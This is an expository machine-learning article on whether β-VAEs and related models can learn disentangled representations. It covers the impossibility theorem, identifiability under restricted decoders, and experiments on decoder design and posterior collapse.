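A variational autoencoder can have the same problem. Suppose the white shape's horizontal and vertical positions, measured from the centre of the frame, are independent standard Gaussians. The shape's distance and direction from the centre are then also independent. A decoder could use one coordinate for distance and one for direction, each rescaled to follow the Gaussian prior, and produce the same distribution of images. Moving the shape outwards is always perpendicular to moving it around the centre. If equal shifts in any direction change the image equally, the columns of J are therefore orthogonal wherever both are defined.

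Increasing the distance coordinate moves the shape right for some values of the direction coordinate and up for others. Taken alone, the distance coordinate carries 0.91 nats about horizontal position and the direction coordinate carries 1.17. The amounts for vertical position are the same. Each coordinate therefore mixes both factors, even though the penalty c is zero. The direction coordinate has to jump somewhere, which breaks the smoothness assumptions of Reizinger and colleagues, but the share of images near the jump shrinks as the noise does. Allen's second condition would exclude this code, because the same change in direction moves the shape further when the distance is larger, but the small-noise objective does not enforce that condition. On dSprites, positions fill a square evenly, which makes distance and direction dependent, so this particular substitution would not reproduce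 the data.

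## Can a flexible decoder mix the factors again?

Yes, if the only requirement is that the model generates the right images. Independent factors can be mixed into new coordinates that are just as independent, and a flexible decoder can undo the mixing before generating the image. The β-VAE objective favors some of these codes over others, but the preference can be weak, and small changes to the images can change which codes it favors. Restricting the decoder to a suitable class of functions makes the factors unique again.

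### Twisting a Gaussian code

Suppose the horizontal position h and the vertical position v of the white shape are independent standard Gaussians, and each has its own coordinate. Now turn every circle around the origin of the code by an angle a(r) that depends on its radius r:

u₁ = h cos a(r) − v sin a(r)

u₂ = h sin a(r) + v cos a(r)

Turning a circle keeps each point on that circle, and the Gaussian density is constant along it, so the distribution doesn't change. The new coordinates u₁ and u₂ are therefore also independent standard Gaussians.

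Let the angle be 22.5 degrees per unit of radius. With v = 0, a shape at h = 1 gets the code (0.92, 0.38), one at h = 2 gets (1.41, 1.41), and one at h = 3 gets (1.15, 2.77). Moving the shape straight to the right changes both coordinates, and the first rises and then falls. Over all images, h correlates with u₁ at 0.71 and with u₂ at 0.65. The SAP score drops from 1 for the original code to 0.09 for the new one.

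The decoder loses no information, because the radius is the same in both codes. It can compute a(r) from the radius, turn the point back by that angle, and draw the image from h and v as before. A linear decoder could undo a turn by one fixed angle, but not a turn that varies with the radius.

### The impossibility theorem

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that, for two or more independent factors with any densities, infinitely many one-to-one maps leave the joint distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every factor. For each map, a decoder that first inverts it generates exactly the same distribution of images as the original decoder.

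The proof uses a rotation instead of a twist. It replaces each factor with its rank, a number between 0 and 1, and converts the ranks to standard Gaussians. It then rotates these with a matrix that has no zero entries and reverses the two conversions. For example, if both positions are spread evenly over the frame, a shape at 90% of the width and 50% of the height has Gaussian coordinates 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation makes both 0.91, and converting back gives the code (0.82, 0.82). A shape in the middle keeps the code (0.5, 0.5), so moving it horizontally to 90% of the width changes both coordinates equally.

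The result comes from nonlinear independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent variables from an unknown nonlinear mixture. Hyvarinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, showed that the problem always has infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains, for any two variables x₁ and x₂ one can construct a function of both that is independent of x₁. A standard way is to take the rank of x₂ among all cases with the same x₁, because this rank is evenly distributed whatever x₁ is. A solution can therefore have even the mixture h + v as one independent factor, with the rank of v among cases with the same h + v as the other.

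The twist can also be local. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe a version, which they credit to Hyvarinen and Pajunen, for factors spread evenly over a cube. It rotates the codes inside a ball within the cube by an angle that falls to zero at the ball's edge, and leaves every code outside the ball unchanged. Knowing the right coordinates for most images therefore does not determine them for the rest, unless the decoder is restricted.

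### What does the theorem mean for a β-VAE?

The theorem compares models only by the distribution of images they generate. The β-VAE objective also depends on how well the approximate posterior fits the true one, and the diagonal restriction affects that fit.

Without the restriction, the twist leaves the objective unchanged for every β. The decoder undoes the twist, so the reconstructions are the same. The rate is also the same, because applying a one-to-one map to both the posterior and the prior does not change their KL divergence, and this map leaves the prior unchanged. The theorem therefore applies fully to the β-VAE.

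With a diagonal posterior, the twist has a cost. Neighbouring circles turn by different angles, which shears the code and makes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian non-orthogonal. Suppose equal shifts in any direction change the image equally, and the noise in the code is small. The penalty from the previous section, averaged around a circle of radius r, is then

ln( 1 + (r a′(r))² / 4 ),

where a′(r) is the change in angle, in radians, per unit of radius. For the twist of 22.5 degrees per unit, the average over all images is 0.07 nats at β = 1. Twisting twice as fast raises it to 0.25 nats. Turning every circle by the same angle costs nothing, because a′(r) is zero. These are small amounts compared with the rate of more than 20 nats at which Burgess and colleagues obtained good reconstructions of dSprites.

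Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, tested the effect of restricting a β-VAE to a diagonal posterior. They replaced that posterior with a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes Gaussian noise into more complicated distributions, and kept the rest of the model. Over ten seeds, the mean MIG fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on dSprites and from 0.228 to 0.062 on Shapes3D. This agrees with the earlier comparison by Rolínek and colleagues, who let the latent dimensions be correlated in the posterior but kept it Gaussian. The flow could have matched the prior better, so the drop also counts against the view that independence alone separates the factors.

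The network also favours the simpler code, because to use the twisted code it has to learn to undo the twist as well as draw the shape. A small network, or one trained only briefly, may not learn both. The theorem assumes that any decoder is available, so we can't use it to work out how strongly these limits favour the simpler code.

But no model's bias toward certain codes can work for every list of factors. Suppose two programs draw white shapes. One samples independent Gaussian values for h and v, and the other samples u₁ and u₂ and converts them to a position. Their images have the same distribution, so any training method learns the same codes from both. If a code separates h and v, it mixes u₁ and u₂. A β-VAE can therefore separate the chosen factors only when the codes it tends to learn happen to match them.

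### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues also measured how reliable the methods were in practice. They trained six variants of the variational autoencoder, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on seven data sets. For each variant and data set, they used six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each, which makes 12,600 models. All the models had the same convolutional architecture, and the researchers used six scores to measure disentanglement.

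Method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets the network's starting values and other random parts of training. No method was consistently the best. A run with a lucky seed often scored higher at a poor setting than a run with an unlucky seed did at a good setting.

This spread would matter less if one could pick out the good runs. The researchers tried four quantities that require no labels: the reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the overall objective and the estimated total correlation. None consistently predicted the disentanglement scores. The researchers also used labels to choose the best method and setting with one seed, then compared that choice on a new seed with a randomly picked model.

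| Where the choice was tested | Trials in which it did at least as well as a random model |
|---|---|
| Same data set, same score | 80.7% |
| Same data set, another score | 62.6% |
| Another data set, same score | 59.3% |
| Another data set, another score | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would give about 50%, so little of the advantage carried over to a new data set. Even with a good setting, the result still depends on the random seed.

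The study does not test the theorem directly. The seeds may lead to different codes because several codes are almost equally good, as suggested by how little the twist worsens the objective, or because training stops at poor solutions. The study also does not show how the decoder's flexibility affects the result, because the architecture never varied. The spread has persisted. In the 2026 experiments by Simon and colleagues, the β-VAE had a mean MIG of 0.228 on Shapes3D, with a standard deviation of 0.179.

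### Small changes to the images

If a β-VAE separates the factors because its inductive biases match the data, changing the data slightly should be enough to make it fail. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) generated such changes automatically in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*.

They trained several β-VAEs on the same images and kept the ones with the highest and the lowest MIG. They then froze both encoders and trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, based only on the image's true factors. This network learned to make the changed image easier to reconstruct from the mixed code and harder to reconstruct from the separated one. No pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, and the true factors of every image stayed the same. They then trained new models on the changed images. As a control, they added random pixel noise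 of the same maximum size.

The table gives the mean MIG over ten seeds.

| Model | dSprites: original | dSprites: changed | dSprites: noise | Shapes3D: original | Shapes3D: changed | Shapes3D: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
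| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

A plain autoencoder, whose training favors no particular axes, scored 0.09 on the original dSprites and 0.06 on the original Shapes3D. The attack therefore lowered the β-VAE's scores to about the level of chance alignment.

The evidence is much clearer on Shapes3D, where random noise did not harm the variational models. On dSprites, noise alone lowered the β-VAE's score to 0.14, and it hurt FactorVAE more than the attack did. Zietlow and colleagues attribute this to the small variance among dSprites images, which lets noise hide weak factors such as rotation. They also found that a much stronger penalty recovered part of the lost score, but only in models that had dropped too many coordinates to encode all the factors.

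The attack works because the diagonal posterior responds to local variance, and a faint pattern can change that variance while hardly affecting the differences between distant images. PCL (permutation contrastive learning), which uses no variational objective, kept its score. It learns from the order of images in time, information that a β-VAE does not have. But SlowVAE also uses temporal information and still lost most of its score on Shapes3D, so the extra information was not enough to protect a variational model.

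### Which images count as close?

The reconstruction loss determines which images are close to each other, so it can also determine whether the model can detect the factors. Michlo, Klein and James (2022), in *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement*, measured the average squared pixel difference between dSprites images that differ in only one factor. It was 0.058 for horizontal position, 0.057 for vertical position, 0.025 for size, 0.022 for shape and 0.017 for rotation. Burgess and colleagues had found that their model encoded the factors in the same order.

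Michlo and colleagues then designed images in which pixel distance does not reflect how far an object has moved. Each image in their XYSquares data set has a red, a green and a blue square of 8 by 8 pixels. Each square can occupy any cell of an 8-by-8 grid, which gives 8⁶ = 262,144 images. Because the cells do not overlap, moving a square to the next cell changes exactly as many pixels as moving it across the frame. The summed squared difference between two images is 128 times the number of squares that have moved.

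The loss would be the same if someone shuffled the 64 cells of this grid, even though a person sees rows and columns. Horizontal and vertical position are therefore just one of a huge number of equally good ways to label the cells with two numbers. A convolutional network treats neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, but in the experiments this was not enough. The β-VAE scored far worse on XYSquares than on the standard data sets, and so did Ada-GVAE, which gets some supervision from image pairs that share factors.

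Reducing the spacing between cells from 8 pixels to 1, so that neighbouring squares overlap, improved the scores. Michlo and colleagues also improved disentanglement greatly by changing only the loss, with the same images and factors. They blurred the original and the reconstruction with a 63-by-63-pixel filter and added the squared difference between the blurred images to the loss. Blurred squares overlap more the closer they are, so the loss grows with the distance between them.

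They conclude that disentanglement is largely accidental, and that researchers have been wrong to focus on the penalty on information. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. By their own account, distances between images matter only because the penalty makes the posteriors overlap. Distances also cannot set the axes without the diagonal posterior, and the images and the loss determine which axes it favours.

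### Decoders that cannot undo the mixing

In the impossibility theorem, the decoder can be any function. If the decoder is restricted to a smaller class of functions, a code that mixes the factors may need a decoder outside that class. The factors are identifiable within a class of models if any two models in the class that generate the same distribution of images have the same factors, up to a stated ambiguity. The table lists the main results.

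| Decoder | Condition on the factors | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and invertible | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Order, sign and scale of the factors |
| Locally distance-preserving | Independent, at most one Gaussian | Order, sign and zero point |
| Additive over blocks of coordinates | May be dependent | Order of the blocks, and any invertible change within a block |
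| Sparse, with anchor features | Each varies more than it covaries with any other | Order, and a separate rescaling of each factor |
| Orthogonal Jacobian columns, with further conditions | Independent with at most one Gaussian, or all combinations possible | Order, and a separate rescaling of each factor |
| Piecewise affine, with further conditions | A mixture of Gaussians, each with a diagonal covariance matrix | Order, sign, scale and zero point |

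These theorems assume unlimited data, a perfect fit, and images that come from a decoder in the class. They also do not guarantee that a β-VAE will find the factors. For example, the linear β-VAE that learned the mixtures a + b and a − b used only the covariances of the data. If a and b are uniformly distributed instead of Gaussian, linear ICA can recover them from the same measurements, because it uses the whole shape of the distribution. Two Gaussian factors could stay independent after a rotation, so the theorem allows at most one Gaussian factor.

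### Preserving distances, angles or volumes

A decoder preserves distances locally if its Jacobian has orthonormal columns, so that a small step in the code, in any direction, moves the image by the length of that step. If two such decoders produce the same surface of images, then the map from one code to the image and back to the other code also preserves distances. Because the two codes have the same dimension, this map can only rotate, reflect and shift. This rules out the twist, which stretches the code. Only the fixed rotation remains, and non-Gaussian factors rule that out, as in the linear case.

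This class of decoders is useful only if the image has more dimensions than the code. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) points out that with equal dimensions every such decoder is affine (linear plus a shift), so the class adds nothing to linear ICA. When the image has more dimensions, the images can form a curved surface. Images of a round, blurred spot meet the condition, up to a common scale, as long as the spot stays away from the edge of the frame. Equal shifts of the spot change the image by equal amounts, and horizontal and vertical shifts change it in orthogonal directions.

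Buchholz and colleagues extended the result to decoders that preserve angles but may stretch some regions more than others. If there are three or more factors, at most one is Gaussian, and mild smoothness conditions hold, only the factors' order, signs, zero points and one common scale remain undetermined. Requiring the decoder to preserve volume does not prevent mixing, because the twist itself preserves volume. Buchholz and colleagues proved that similar mixings exist for any sufficiently smooth distribution of the factors.

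Decoders with orthogonal Jacobian columns matter most here because a diagonal posterior favours them. Buchholz and colleagues proved only local uniqueness for this class, meaning that no gradual deformation can mix the factors if the decoder stays in the class, the distribution of images stays the same, and nothing changes near the edge of the code space. They also gave a counterexample to full uniqueness, based on polar coordinates like the distance-and-direction code in the previous section.

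Simon and colleagues prove full uniqueness in 2026 by adding conditions. The decoder has to be smooth in a strong sense up to the edge of its domain, which excludes polar coordinates because they collapse at the centre. The factors may be dependent, as long as every combination of their values can occur. The proof also needs a technical condition: if the Jacobian columns of two decoders in the class turn relative to each other, this turning must already appear when the coordinates vary one at a time. Because this condition concerns pairs of decoders, one cannot check it from the true decoder alone.

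Simon and colleagues present the theorem as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentangling is impossible. It does not contradict Locatello's theorem, which allows any decoder, including those without orthogonal columns. Their experiments illustrate both results. Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows on data with three, six or nine factors, generated by maps with orthogonal columns. The unrestricted flows matched the data distribution but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty on non-orthogonal columns matched the distribution equally well and often recovered the factors almost perfectly, even when the factors were dependent.

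### Sums of parts and sparse features

An additive decoder splits the code into blocks, decodes each block into an image, and adds the images. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved that perfect reconstruction with such a decoder separates the blocks. The result requires the true decoder to be smooth, invertible and additive, with sufficiently nonlinear parts. Nonlinearity is necessary because a linear decoder is additive in any coordinates, so additivity could not distinguish between them.

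In an image of two balls, where each ball's position is a block, the theorem guarantees that no block mixes the two balls. The horizontal and vertical positions of one ball may still be mixed within its block, even by a twist. Additivity also doesn't separate the horizontal and vertical positions of the single white shape, because its image is not the sum of one picture that depends on horizontal position and another that depends on vertical position. Additive decoders therefore suit scenes with several objects better than several properties of one object, and they fit less well when objects hide one another.

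Additive decoders can generate combinations of factors that never appeared in training. If the training images show each ball high at some point but never both at once, the decoder can still draw both balls high, because it has learned each part separately. In simulations by Lachapelle and colleagues, a decoder without the additive structure neither separated the blocks nor produced the missing combinations.

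In a sparse decoder, each output depends on only a few factors. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (2021) relies on anchor features, outputs that depend on a single factor. In a collection of articles, a word used only in writing about sport could be an anchor for that topic. Two anchors of the same factor covary more strongly with each other than with other features, so they can be found. Their common factor is then known up to a rescaling, since nothing else affects them. The condition fails if every article about sport also discusses politics. The condition also fails for the white shape, because the pixels the shape can reach generally depend on both its positions and its size.

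### Flexible decoders with a less symmetrical prior

One can also keep the decoder flexible and restrict the distribution of the factors. In *Beyond ICA*, Wu (2026) studies piecewise affine decoders, which apply a different affine rule in each region of the code. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, are piecewise affine. The paper's theorem covers codes and data of equal dimension, and it allows decoders that jump at the borders between regions or give several codes the same output.

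The prior has to be a mixture of Gaussians that no affine change of coordinates maps onto itself. A standard Gaussian does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not cover the usual prior of a β-VAE. The theorem also requires that each affine rule in the decoder has a border in the data at which it alone switches on or off, and that no two combinations of a rule and a mixture component produce the same Gaussian in the data. The model is then unique up to one affine map. If each Gaussian in the mixture has a diagonal covariance matrix, that map can only reorder, rescale and shift the coordinates.

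This kind of uniqueness rules out two codes fitting exactly equally well, but they can still fit almost equally well. Some smooth mixings preserve a Gaussian mixture, just as the twist preserves a single Gaussian. These mixings are not piecewise affine, but a ReLU network with enough regions can approximate the decoder that undoes one as closely as desired. With a finite number of images, the mixed code may therefore fit practically as well as the true one.

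## What happens in experiments when the decoder is simpler or more complex?

The experiments show no single trend. A decoder that makes position easy to draw separated the factors better than a standard decoder. But adding layers to either decoder often raised the disentanglement score too, partly because the code then left out some of the factors. If a decoder can model the data without the code, it tends not to use the code at all.

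### Giving every pixel its coordinates

The standard image decoder passes the code through fully connected layers and then enlarges the result step by step with deconvolutional layers. These layers apply the same small filters everywhere, so a filter receives no direct information about its position in the image. To draw a white square ten pixels from the left edge, the network has to learn a complicated function that derives the position from the edges of its layers and from the first, very coarse layer.

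Watters, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial Broadcast Decoder*, proposed a simpler design. Their decoder copies the whole code to each of the 64 by 64 pixels and adds two fixed numbers to each copy, the pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates. A few convolutional layers then compute the colour of each pixel. For a white square with centre (h, v) and width s, the pixel at (i, j) is white if

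|i − h| ≤ s/2 and |j − v| ≤ s/2,

so drawing the square takes little more than a comparison. The decoder receives no labels, and the encoder still has to learn to put the position into the code.

The main test used a coloured version of dSprites with eight factors: two for position, three for colour, and one each for size, shape and rotation. The models were ordinary variational autoencoders with β = 1 and ten coordinates. Watters and colleagues chose the architectures by their training loss, without considering disentanglement. The new decoder had a lower loss than the standard one and a higher mean MIG (0.147 compared with 0.052). It also improved FactorVAE and β-VAEs with β between 0.4 and 5.4.

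A MIG of 0.147 is still low, but when Watters and colleagues changed one coordinate at a time in a run with the median score, they saw all eight factors in separate coordinates. Part of the discrepancy may come from colour, because MIG depends on which three numbers the test uses to describe colour. For example, a code that separates red, green and blue scores badly if the test uses hue, saturation and brightness.

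### Which part of the design helps?

Watters and colleagues changed parts of the decoder to find out which ones mattered. In one test, they shuffled the coordinate pairs among the pixels once and kept that arrangement fixed. Each pixel still had a unique pair, but neighbouring pixels no longer had neighbouring coordinates. In another test, they replaced the three convolutional layers with upsampling layers, so that the decoder copied the code to a coarser grid and then enlarged it.

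| Decoder | MIG | Training loss | Rate (nats) | Coordinates in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial Broadcast | 0.147 ± 0.057 | 329 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| With shuffled coordinates | 0.104 ± 0.025 | 363 | 26.6 | 9.0 |
| With three upsampling layers | 0.110 ± 0.032 | 330 | 24.2 | 7.4 |
| Standard | 0.052 ± 0.020 | 347 | 25.8 | 8.0 |

Shuffling removed a little under half of the gain in MIG and made the loss worse than the standard decoder's. The order of the coordinates therefore matters, not just that each pixel has its own label. Upsampling lowered MIG while the loss and the rate hardly changed, so two models can describe the data equally well and still differ in how well they separate the factors. A single upsampling layer did not lower MIG, which was 0.149.

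Adding coordinates alone is not enough either. An earlier design, CoordConv, adds them to every layer of the standard decoder but keeps all the upsampling. In tests by Watters and colleagues, its latent code changed smoothly with position, but its MIG was about the same as the standard decoder's.

Even with shuffled coordinates or three upsampling layers, the new decoder scored about twice as high as the standard one. It also has fewer layers and no fully connected ones, and the tests do not show how much each difference contributes. Scores varied widely between runs, but with 25 runs in each main setting, the gap between the new and standard decoders is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller gaps between the variants are less certain.

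### Plotting a grid of true positions

Watters and colleagues distrusted any single score, so they also looked at the codes themselves. They trained models on images of a white circle that varied only in position, with 15 runs per decoder. They then encoded images with circle positions on a regular grid and plotted the codes in the two most informative coordinates. The grid appeared almost undistorted with the new decoder, even in the run with the lowest MIG, but the standard decoder bent it badly and in some runs folded it over.

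In the low-scoring run of the new decoder, the grid was rotated relative to the axes, and its MIG was near zero, lower than that of a badly entangled code from the standard decoder. Watters and colleagues see this as a weakness of MIG, because they consider a rotation that mixes only the two position factors harmless and object only to one that mixes position with colour. MIG also fails to penalise a fold along a factor's axis, because it measures how much information a coordinate carries about a factor, not whether the two change in the same order.

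The decoder's structure helps to explain why its codes were rotated but not folded. Its first layer takes weighted sums of the code's coordinates, so it can undo a fixed rotation without extra layers, while undoing a fold or a twist requires more. Training with a simple decoder therefore tends to produce a flat code, but any rotation of that code works equally well for the decoder. The diagonal posterior also does little to determine the rotation here, because the grid is nearly undistorted and lacks the stretching near the edges of the frame that would make the choice of axes matter.

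The results for circles that varied in horizontal position and hue fit this account. These two factors need not have the same precision, and the new decoder's codes were always aligned with the axes. The code was nearly linear in position and curved in hue. Watters and colleagues note that the objective does not favour a linear code, and they attribute the linearity to the decoder, which can compute a linear relation to the pixel coordinates more easily than a curved one. When the circles varied only in redness and greenness, the new decoder's advantage was much less clear. Three of the 15 runs with the standard decoder had a MIG near zero, and the new decoder may avoid such failures.

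The benefit was especially large for small objects. When the circles were 10% as wide as the frame, images of circles at nearby positions shared few pixels, and the standard decoder learned a code with breaks in it, as expected from the XYSquares results of Michlo and colleagues. The new decoder separated the two position coordinates and hue, even when the circles were 7.5% as wide as the frame. The order in its code seems to have come from the decoder's structure rather than the loss.

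In another test, the training data contained no circles in the middle of the frame, which made the two position coordinates statistically dependent. With the new decoder, the codes for the missing positions continued the grid across the gap in almost straight lines. With the standard decoder, the codes were even more tangled than before. When the data with position and hue had a similar gap, FactorVAE's penalty on dependence shrank the unused region of the code and distorted the grid.

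### Adding layers

Results from decoders of different depths are easy to misread. Watters and colleagues trained the new decoder with two to five convolutional layers on the coloured sprites.

| Layers | MIG | Training loss | Rate (nats) | Coordinates in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.076 ± 0.038 | 339 | 27.5 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 0.147 ± 0.057 | 329 | 24.4 | 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.157 ± 0.045 | 341 | 22.6 | 5.9 |
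| 5 | 0.173 ± 0.059 | 340 | 22.7 | 5.7 |

Adding a third layer improved both the reconstructions and MIG, so two layers were probably too few to draw the sprites well. With more layers, the reconstructions got worse and the code began to lose factors, usually colour first, then rotation, shape, size and position. MIG still rose slightly, but the increase from three to five layers was small compared with the spread between runs.

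The model with five layers encoded fewer of the eight factors than the model with two, but it separated some factors better. Although a missing factor contributes nothing to MIG, the sum of the gaps for all eight factors rose from 0.61 with two layers to 1.38 with five, so the gaps for the remaining factors must have grown by more than the gaps for the lost factors shrank.

The standard decoder shows this more clearly. When Watters and colleagues increased its fully connected layers from one to three, its MIG rose from 0.052 to 0.144, almost the score of the Spatial Broadcast decoder, so the two would look about equally good by MIG alone. But the standard decoder's rate fell from 25.8 to 19.7 nats, the number of coordinates in use fell from 8.0 to 5.2, and the loss rose from 347 to 365.

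The missing factors are probably due to training rather than the objective. A five-layer decoder can imitate a three-layer one if its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, so its lowest possible loss is no higher. But the five-layer decoder reached a higher loss in training.

Extra layers had a different effect on Shapes3D, a dataset of images of an object in a room. A decoder with three convolutional layers used 8.7 coordinates to describe six factors. Watters and colleagues then added fully connected layers that process the code before the decoder copies it to the pixels.

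| Added layers | MIG | Reconstruction error | Rate (nats) | Coordinates in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.541 ± 0.091 | 4,010 | 29.3 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 0.538 ± 0.105 | 4,003 | 19.3 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 0.574 ± 0.096 | 3,999 | 18.5 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 0.659 ± 0.123 | 4,002 | 18.3 | 5.7 |

With the deeper decoder, the rate fell by 11 nats while the reconstructions improved, so the code had become less redundant. This is plausibly because some of these factors have complicated effects. For example, as the hue of a wall changes, its red, green and blue values rise and fall at different points. A shallow decoder may need several coordinates to produce these changes, whereas a deeper one can compute all three values from one.

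Whether a simpler decoder helps therefore depends on how easily it can compute the function from the factors to the image. If that function is too hard for it, the encoder has to spread one factor over several coordinates.

Qiao, Li and colleagues (2019), who won a competition on images from MPI3D with FactorVAE, argued in *Disentanglement Challenge* for larger encoders and decoders. They expected these to reconstruct the images better and so align the code better with the factors. However, their reported experiments varied the length of training and the size of the code, not the depth of the decoder. MIG was 0.059 after 30,000 training steps, 0.074 after 500,000 and 0.389 after a million. Enlarging the code from 256 to 2,048 coordinates lowered MIG from 0.417 to 0.006 but raised DCI, another disentanglement score, from 0.579 to 0.635. These results are good evidence for longer training,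 but they provide little evidence about the effect of the decoder's capacity.

### When the decoder does not need the code

The standard and Spatial Broadcast decoders compute each pixel's probability from the code alone. An autoregressive decoder, such as PixelCNN++, also uses the earlier pixels or words. A large enough autoregressive decoder can represent any distribution of the data without a code.

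For example, suppose a white square ten pixels wide is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 positions, one pixel apart. An autoregressive decoder predicts the image row by row. Its loss reaches ln 1,024, or 6.9 nats, by the first white pixel. That pixel fixes the position of the square, so the rest of the image adds no loss. Putting the position into the code would also take at least 6.9 nats, so using the code doesn't lower the total. Without the code, a decoder that treats the pixels as independent can at best predict how often each pixel is white, which gives a loss of about 359 nats per image. With the position in the code, the pixel loss falls to zero, so using the code lowers the total by about 350 nats.

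In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) explained why a powerful decoder would usually ignore the code even if training worked perfectly. Their argument uses the same identity as the proof for linear decoders, which is that the loss at β = 1 equals −ln p(x) plus the KL divergence from the encoder's posterior to the true one. If the decoder can model the data by itself, the first term is at its minimum with or without the code. The second term is zero when the code is empty, because both posteriors then equal the prior. When the decoder uses the code, the encoder usually cannot match the true posterior exactly, so the second term is positive. The empty code therefore gives a lower loss, even at a β too low to cause collapse in a weaker decoder.

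Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) had run into this problem in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. Their encoder and decoder were LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence word by word, and the rate fell to zero in nearly all ordinary training runs. To prevent this, they proposed raising the weight on the rate gradually from 0 to 1, and hiding some of the earlier words from the decoder during training so that it had to get more information from the code.

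The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English sentences. It lists the average negative log-probability of a test sentence, which includes the rate for the models with a code.

| Decoder | Cost without a code | Cost with a code | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the earlier words | 100 | 101 | 2 |
| Receives no earlier words | 135 | 125 | 15 |

The code lowered the loss only for the weaker decoder, which still did far worse than the stronger decoder without a code. Making the decoder weaker therefore put more information into the code but gave a poorer model of the sentences. Weakening the decoder less can avoid much of this decline in quality. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) shows that the rate grows as training hides more of the earlier words. It also reports that hiding a suitable share can improve the model, because doing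 so acts as a form of smoothing.

Bowman and colleagues put more emphasis on how training proceeds. Early on, the code is mostly noise, and the decoder can improve faster by learning from the preceding words. Once the decoder ignores the code, the encoder receives almost no gradient and cannot recover. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. A gradual schedule can help if a good solution with a useful code exists, but it does not change which solution is best.

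Alemi and colleagues instead kept a powerful decoder and varied β, the weight on the information penalty. They trained the same model, with a PixelCNN++ decoder and a flexible learned prior, on handwritten digits at four values of β.

| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 |
| 1.00 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128.4 |
| 0.10 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 |

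At β = 1.10, the model generated convincing digits unrelated to the input, such as a 3 for an 8. At β = 1, the code preserved the kind of digit and the stroke width, while other details varied. The sums for these two models differ by only 0.3 nats, so the ordinary objective barely distinguishes an empty code from a useful one. Of the 12 architectures in the study, only this one encoded just these broad features at β = 1. The other models with powerful decoders did not use the code, and those with simple decoders also encoded fine detail.

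The empty code at β = 1.10 matches the prediction of Alemi and colleagues' theory for a nearly unlimited decoder. They measured rate and distortion, not disentanglement, so their study does not show whether a powerful decoder trained at a low β separates the factors.

### Choosing what the code leaves out

A decoder can also be powerful in some respects and limited in others. Chen, Kingma and colleagues used this to control what enters the code. Their decoder predicts each pixel from the code and a small patch of earlier pixels, so it can model texture without the code but needs the code for structure that extends beyond the patch.

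On handwritten digits, the model's code had a rate of 19.2 bits per image, compared with 37.3 bits when the same model used a decoder that treats the pixels as independent. The reconstructions kept the overall structure of the digit but changed local details and sometimes the width of the strokes. The researchers exempted a small amount of information from the penalty during training, so the 19.2-bit rate does not reflect the decoder alone.

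On small colour photographs, larger patches left only the rough shape of the object in the code. The code often lost part of the colour too, probably because nearby pixels predict colour well. When the decoder received only a greyscale version of the earlier pixels, it could no longer copy colour from them. The code then kept more of the colour, and the reconstructed objects were easier to recognise.

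The method can lose information that people care about. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, some reconstructions turned into different characters because small patches contain more of the meaningful variation in these images. The method also controls which information is kept, but not how it is divided among the coordinates. Chen, Kingma and colleagues did not test whether each factor had its own coordinate.

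### Linear decoders for gene expression

Biologists have also used very simple decoders so that they can read the decoder's weights. Svensson, Gayoso and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable factor models of single-cell RNA-seq via variational autoencoders*, modelled counts of RNA molecules in single cells, which show how active each gene is. They kept a neural network as the encoder but replaced the decoder network with a matrix. Each entry gives the effect of one coordinate on one gene, like a loading in factor analysis.

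They fitted a model with 20 coordinates to 125,775 cells from mouse embryos. Two of the coordinates together distinguished three cell types. One coordinate varied with *Pou5f1* and *Tdgf1*, two genes important in the epiblast, the tissue that gives rise to the body. The other varied with the beta-globin genes, which red blood cells need to make haemoglobin. The linear decoder had a higher reconstruction error than a neural network, but its coordinates were less correlated. A nonlinear decoder has less need for uncorrelated coordinates, because it can produce very different gene expression along a straight line in the code.

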